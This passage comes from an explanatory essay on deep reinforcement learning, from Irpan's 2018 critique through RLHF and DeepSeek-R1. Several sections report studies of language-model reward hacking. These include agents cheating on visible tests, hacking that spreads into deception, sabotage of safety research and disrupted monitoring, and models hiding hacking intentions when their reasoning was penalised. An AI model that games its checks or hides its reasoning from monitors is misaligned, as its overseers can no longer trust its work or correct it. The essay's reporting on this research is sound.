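Language models are different because they don't start from random behaviour. Pretraining on human text gives them a good idea of what both solutions and shortcuts look like. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that earlier agents found their hacks by chance, and that these hacks were either simple or slow to learn, while recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and then carry out a hack in several steps. In one benchmark study in Rogero's review, models wrote out an explicit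 rationale in 72% of hacking episodes.

Agents can therefore hack a task before anyone rewards them for hacking it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's example to copy. Irpan's ranking of the two failures was probably right for the agents of 2018. Clever exploits were rare then partly because random exploration seldom found them, but that no longer limits language models.

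### Overfitting, and habits that spread

An agent may earn a high score as intended and still have learned something very narrow. Irpan repeats a joke that reinforcement learning is the only area of machine learning where it is socially acceptable to train on the test set. In supervised learning, researchers hold back some examples to check that a model has done more than memorize its training data. A DQN agent was usually tested on the same game it was trained on, so researchers could not tell from its score whether it had learned anything general.

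Irpan gives an example from his own work with Raghu and colleagues (2017), who studied a simple two-player game with a known optimal strategy. The first player always used that strategy, and the second became very good by training against it. But the second player did worse against opponents who made mistakes, even though they should have been easier to beat. A perfect opponent never creates the positions that follow from a mistake, so the second player had never encountered them in training.

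Lanctot and colleagues (2017) found something similar in a game of laser tag. They trained pairs of agents together in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The agents in each pair learned to approach and shoot each other, but when the researchers matched the first player from one run with the second player from another, this behaviour broke down. Irpan's explanation is that agents trained against one another become very good at beating each other, which helps little against an unfamiliar opponent.

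Irpan acknowledges that self-play seems to contradict this. AlphaGo trained partly by playing against itself, then beat people it had never played. His intuition is that two agents learning at the same pace keep challenging each other, while an agent that gets ahead learns only to exploit its weaker opponent. Self-play keeps the opponents evenly matched because they are copies of one agent, while two separate agents may learn at different rates.

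Irpan accepted that training on many different environments would in principle solve the problem, but deep RL had no "ImageNet for control". ImageNet is a huge collection of labelled photographs. A network trained on it learns visual features that transfer to other tasks, so someone with a new image problem can start from that network and need far less data. OpenAI had tried to provide an equivalent for choosing actions with Universe, a large set of games and other programs, but Irpan had heard that it was too difficult for agents to solve. He did see one hopeful sign in DeepMind's parkour agents, which learned more easily when the obstacles were more varied, since a policy could no longer be fitted to a single course.

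For language models, pretraining has supplied much of what Irpan was missing, but bad habits can now generalise as well. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, without any training in between, compared with 32% of those that had seen no such example. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* describes a study, published by Anthropic in November 2025, in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to hack rewards and then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to hack, and it also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, none of which the researchers had trained it to do.

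They then tried to correct this with ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, much as the player trained on perfect opponents did well only against them. More varied safety training worked better, which fits Irpan's advice about varied environments. "Inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, also worked better. The model still learned to hack, but this no longer led it to misbehave in other ways.

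How far a habit spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to study how hacking emerges. Reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that learning to hack one problem tends not to make Qwen 3, the model family they used, more likely to hack others. Hacking spread between problems much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models when the researchers trained them on examples of it. The hints in Anthropic's experiment may therefore have mattered a good deal, and its result may not hold for every model trained on a flawed reward.

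### Irpan's worry about o1

Irpan returned to these questions in December 2024, by then working on AI safety. OpenAI had released o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of thought before answering. Irpan found this exciting "in a slightly worrying way". He wrote that reinforcement learning and search are "uniquely awful at learning the wrong goal, or finding holes in ..."

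Irpan imagined two equally capable systems, one trained mostly by supervised learning with a little reinforcement learning at the end, and the other mostly by reinforcement learning and search. He guessed that the first was 5 to 50 times more likely to be aligned, meaning that it would pursue what its designers intended, but he made no claim about the absolute odds. A system that imitates human text probably makes decisions somewhat as people do, whereas the other system depends on its reward function and data to specify everything its designers want.

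Language models had seemed fairly easy to steer up to then, and Irpan credited a restraint built into their training. When developers train a model on human ratings, they usually maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, and KL measures how far π has moved from π₀ by averaging log(π/π₀) over the answers that π gives. Suppose the old model would give a certain strange answer once in a million times and the new one gives it half the time. The penalty on that answer is β × ln(500,000), or about 13β, so the answer must earn a lot of extra reward to outweigh it. Irpan thought this penalty had kept models "on rails", and that so far they had needed only shallow guidance. But the penalty only discourages answers that were unlikely under the old model, and a model trained on a great deal of human code is not very unlikely to write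 a program that hard-codes the expected result of a test.

He also worried about supervision. Users had reported stray Chinese and Sanskrit in the summaries of o1's reasoning. He speculated that training had rewarded the model for fitting its reasoning into a limited budget, which would favour compressed notation over readable English. He recalled a 2017 Facebook experiment in which two negotiating programs drifted into nonsense because their reward did not favour readable text. He had found the newspaper scare stories about it laughable at the time, but "less silly" now that a far more capable model showed signs of the same drift.

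Later findings support his general claim more than they support the word "uniquely". Rogero cites a comparison in which models with more reinforcement learning after pretraining tended to reward hack more, and a study in which OpenAI's o3 increasingly favoured the grader over human instructions during training. But models trained with supervised learning also exploit unintended shortcuts. In a 2018 study, networks trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. They did much worse on scans from other hospitals.

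In 2025, researchers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's models well enough to catch some of them planning their hacks in plain words, such as "Let's hack." When the researchers penalised such thoughts during training, the models could learn to hide their intentions and keep hacking.

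## When did the essay say deep RL works, and does later reinforcement learning fit?

Irpan found few successes for deep RL outside research. The best examples he could find in products were two Google projects, one to reduce the power used by data centres and one to design image-recognition networks automatically. Other companies might have been using it quietly, but he thought it more likely that the method wasn't robust enough yet. Several people also told him, wrongly, that Libratus and DeepStack, poker programs that had beaten professionals, used deep RL.

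He then listed the projects in which deep RL had learned something impressive or beaten earlier methods, and asked what they had in common.

### Five properties

Irpan names five properties that make learning easier. None is required, but a problem that has more of them is a better candidate.

The most obvious condition that helps deep RL is that the agent can generate almost unlimited experience, as in a board game or a fast simulator. Simplifying the problem and using self-play in a competitive game also help. Irpan thought a common mistake was to "dream too big", when researchers could try an easy version first and extend it later.

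The other two properties concern the reward. Ideally, the reward is clean, meaning an agent can learn from it but can't game it, as with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the designer has to shape the reward, it should at least be rich, so that feedback comes often and soon after the action. In the battle game Dota 2, for example, a bot can earn reward for every hit that lands.

The table applies the five properties to four of his examples. AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, and neural architecture search uses reinforcement learning to design neural networks.

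| Property | AlphaZero | OpenAI's 1v1 Dota 2 bot | Super Smash Bros. bot | Neural architecture search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-unlimited experience | Yes | Perhaps, if the game runs fast enough | Perhaps, for the same reason | No, each attempt means training a network |
| Simplified problem | No, it plays the full games | Yes: one hero, early game only, fixed item purchases | Yes: one character, one stage, no time limit | None mentioned |
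| Self-play | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clean reward | Yes, win or loss | Winning is clean, but the bot also needs shaping | Same as Dota 2 | Yes, the new network's accuracy |
| Rich shaped reward | Not needed | Yes, for hits and kills | Yes, for damage dealt and taken | Not needed, because accuracy is already rich |

Neural architecture search is an exception, because it succeeded without self-play or easily generated experience. It found an excellent design after about 12,800 examples, while other environments took millions. Irpan's explanation is that accuracy is a very informative reward, since the agent can learn from a design choice that raises it from 70% to 71%. He also cites evidence that the effects of hyperparameters are close to independent, and guesses that design choices behave similarly.

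A made-up example shows how much it helps if design choices don't interact. Suppose a design involves 20 choices with 4 options each, which gives about a trillion combinations. Without interactions, the agent needs to learn only how good each of the 80 options is. Among 12,800 random designs, each option appears about 3,200 times. If accuracy varies by 5 points from one design to another, the average for each option is precise to about 5/√3,200, or 0.09 points, so a one-point advantage is easy to detect. The search still took a lot of computation, because every design required training a whole network.

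### A theory that also counts the failures

Irpan calls his criterion for success "very subjective". A bigger weakness is that he derived the properties from successes alone. To know how much a property helps, we also need to know how often projects with that property failed. HalfCheetah, for example, had a simulator and a rich reward, but the robot he trained still slid along on its back.

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) mapped every situation that could arise in 155 short environments, including pieces of Atari games. They then ran two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each environment for five million steps. PPO found the best possible policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

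Suppose we rate each action by the average score that follows if the agent takes that action and then plays at random. Their theory begins with the surprising observation that always taking the highest-rated action is the best possible policy in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO solved 80 of those 104, but only 15 of the other 51.

Harder environments need some lookahead. An agent can try every sequence of k actions, follow each with m rounds of random play, and choose the sequence with the best average. If A actions are available at each step, the effective horizon is

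H = k + log_A(m)

for whichever workable k and m make H smallest. This method needs about T² · A^H steps of experience, where T is the length of an episode. With 50-step episodes and 3 actions, an effective horizon of 4 means about 200,000 steps, and an effective horizon of 10 means about 148 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues used H alone to predict whether PPO would succeed, and were right for 86% of the environments, compared with 75% for the best earlier theory. For DQN the improvement was negligible, from 85% to 86%. They chose the cut-off that best fitted the results, which inflates the accuracy of all these theories.

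The theory supports Irpan's preference for rich rewards. If only one sequence of actions earns anything, H is about as long as the whole episode, and if every correct action earns a point, H is close to 1. Irpan also wanted feedback to follow quickly, but in the theory this matters less than partial credit. H stays low even if the agent receives all its points at the end, because each good action still raises the total.

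H also depends on the starting policy, which is not one of Irpan's five properties. An agent that begins with a pretrained policy can use it in place of random play, which may make good actions much easier to recognise. The researchers found that H predicted how much starting from a pretrained policy would help PPO.

The original theory covered only environments without randomness. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended it to environments where each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. They also built a simple algorithm on the same idea. It succeeded in 85% of the environments where both PPO and DQN succeeded and in none where both failed.

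Neither version of the theory helps much with a new problem, because calculating H exactly requires a complete map of the environment. Irpan advised trying a given reward to find out whether an agent can learn from it.

### Tessler's reply

Two years after the essay, Tessler, then at the Technion in Israel, argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan had raised. They had more sample-efficient algorithms, methods for learning from human preferences, and agents that coped with unfamiliar conditions, such as OpenAI's robot hand, which manipulated a Rubik's cube. Tessler was writing mainly about continuous control, the kind of task found in MuJoCo.

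Irpan counted deep RL as working if agents found good solutions consistently, instead of succeeding under some random seeds and failing completely under others. He thought better algorithms and massive parallel training had achieved this. Researchers in 2026 still report wide variation between seeds, which suggests he was too optimistic.

Some of Tessler's own evidence also supports Irpan. In earlier results, an algorithm called TD3 had failed completely on a simulated humanoid, but with a little tuning Tessler got scores close to the best published ones. He also found that a discount factor of 0.99, which makes an agent plan about 100 steps ahead, was best for one simulated robot and too low for another. An expert could now get good results, but someone using the default settings might still conclude that the method had failed.

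Tessler and Irpan were also answering different questions. Tessler asked whether researchers could reliably solve their benchmark tasks, while Irpan asked whether reinforcement learning would solve the problem somebody had just brought to him.

### How Irpan thought it might improve

The essay ends with a list of plausible futures. Agents might settle for local optima that still beat people, or faster hardware might make wasted experience matter less. Researchers might add extra learning signals, learn good models of the environment, or train on more varied tasks. They might also transfer knowledge between tasks, or start agents with useful assumptions about the world, called a good prior. The other two ideas, fine-tuning and learned rewards, became central to language models.

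Fine-tuning means training a model by some faster method first and using reinforcement learning only to improve it. The first AlphaGo did this, starting with supervised learning. The agent begins reinforcement learning with reasonable behaviour and doesn't have to discover it by chance.

A learned reward replaces the designer's formula with a model trained on human demonstrations or ratings. Irpan was impressed by a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which an agent learned more easily from a reward based on human ratings than from the original hand-written one.

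Chatbot developers later combined the two ideas in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They pretrain a model on text, train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot's answers score well.

In January 2024, Irpan wrote that he used to answer complaints about deep RL's inefficiency by saying that learning from scratch was "insane" but a useful way to compare algorithms, and that people would eventually apply RL to a model trained by other means. "I got my wish, except I'm not happy about it," he wrote. People working on RLHF had told him that almost any RL algorithm gave acceptable results if the preference data was good. He still believed that better general algorithms existed, but it had become hard to justify looking for them when the same computing power could go into more pretraining or supervised training.

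Learned rewards also had a serious weakness. In August 2024 Karpathy wrote that RLHF rewards what looks good to people, and that a model soon learns to game the reward if training continues too long (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog). He thought nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model at scale in an open domain, because a reward equivalent to winning a game was so hard to find.

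### DeepSeek-R1

In mathematics and programming, developers could avoid this problem by checking answers automatically, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). OpenAI had already released o1, but the best public account of the method came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning.

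For each question, the model writes 16 answers, each containing its reasoning and a final result. In mathematics, a program compares the result with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A smaller matter is the layout of the answer, which earns a separate reward. The algorithm, GRPO, then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the others in its group:

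advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If we ignore the layout reward, a smaller group of 8 answers, of which 2 are right, has a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is larger, about +2.65, so a rare success has more influence. If all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the question.

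This is why pretraining matters so much. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a question, a group of 8 attempts contains at least one right answer 57% of the time (1 − 0.9^8). If its chance is one in a million, that happens in about 8 of every million groups. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the lack of any correct attempt a "critical challenge" and notes that one method, DAPO, drops questions with no correct attempts from training. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei recommends training the model by imitation until it succeeds at least sometimes, then having it learn from its own attempts.

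R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek built the final R1 with several rounds of supervised and reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition and about 75% on the 2025 one. The 2025 competition took place after R1 was trained, so R1 had not simply memorised old problems.

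Other groups soon reproduced the method. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists successful open projects, most of which used the same algorithm and similar rewards. Several started from smaller models that had already been trained on R1's answers. We can't tell from a list of successes how many attempts failed, but for questions with known answers, the method had become much closer to the "plug-and-play technology" that Irpan found missing in 2018. By December 2025, Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training language models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

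### Which of the five properties does R1 have?

R1-Zero had plenty of experience to learn from, with 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps of 512 each. DeepSeek also simplified the problem by choosing questions with short answers that a program could check. It left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to tell whether they were correct.

Where automatic checks existed, the reward was clean, though not perfectly, as the cheating on coding tests showed. Guo and colleagues avoided learned rewards for reasoning because they had seen models exploit them. They used one to make R1's general answers more helpful, but only in the last 400 steps of training. When they trained for longer on this kind of reward, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. Irpan's hope for learned rewards therefore came true only in part.

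DeepSeek-R1's results are consistent with the first property on Irpan's list, that experience is easy to generate. Checking a change to a large program took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks. R1 solved 49.2% of such tasks on a standard benchmark, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same pretrained base. In competitive programming, where experience was easy to generate, performance rose from the 59th percentile of human competitors to the 96th.

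But R1 did not use self-play, and its reward was far from rich. An answer could run to 32,768 tokens, or pieces of words, and get only a right-or-wrong score. DeepSeek tried to score individual reasoning steps, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and the scoring model was open to reward hacking.

Pretraining made up for what was missing, because the base model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. In early experiments with two smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, the same kind of reinforcement learning produced no meaningful improvement on AIME. But it did work on a different 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the failures, and what a model has learned beforehand probably matters too.

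Irpan's list of properties thus omitted the one that mattered most for language models, a good starting policy, although he included it among his possible futures. In 2024 he wrote, more precisely, that self-play had needed a true reward that was neither too easy nor too hard to earn, and an environment that was easy to reset and ran faster than real time. R1's training met similar conditions without an opponent. Questions that the model always or never solves give it no useful comparison between attempts, so it learns most from questions it solves only some of the time.

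### Does it keep paying off?

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer, while pretraining gives the model feedback on every token. Karpathy made the same complaint about reinforcement learning earlier. This limit suggests that further gains will be expensive.

OpenAI's charts for o1 support the same conclusion. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME from about 33% to 66%, while letting the trained model think 100 times longer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Getting the second improvement through training alone would take roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

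Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total computation used for training because developers had started from so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the computation used for pretraining. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount.

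One reply is that reinforcement learning is what makes longer thinking useful, so the two are not separate alternatives. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older model without this training, 64 attempts at each AIME problem and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Developers can also pass on the gains to other models without repeating the large-scale reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's answers scored 72.6% on AIME, while a model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

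The charts also describe particular models and methods, and better training questions or algorithms could change the slope. Language models have continued to improve quickly in 2026, so developers have either got more out of reinforcement learning than those charts implied or improved the models in other ways. They publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell which.
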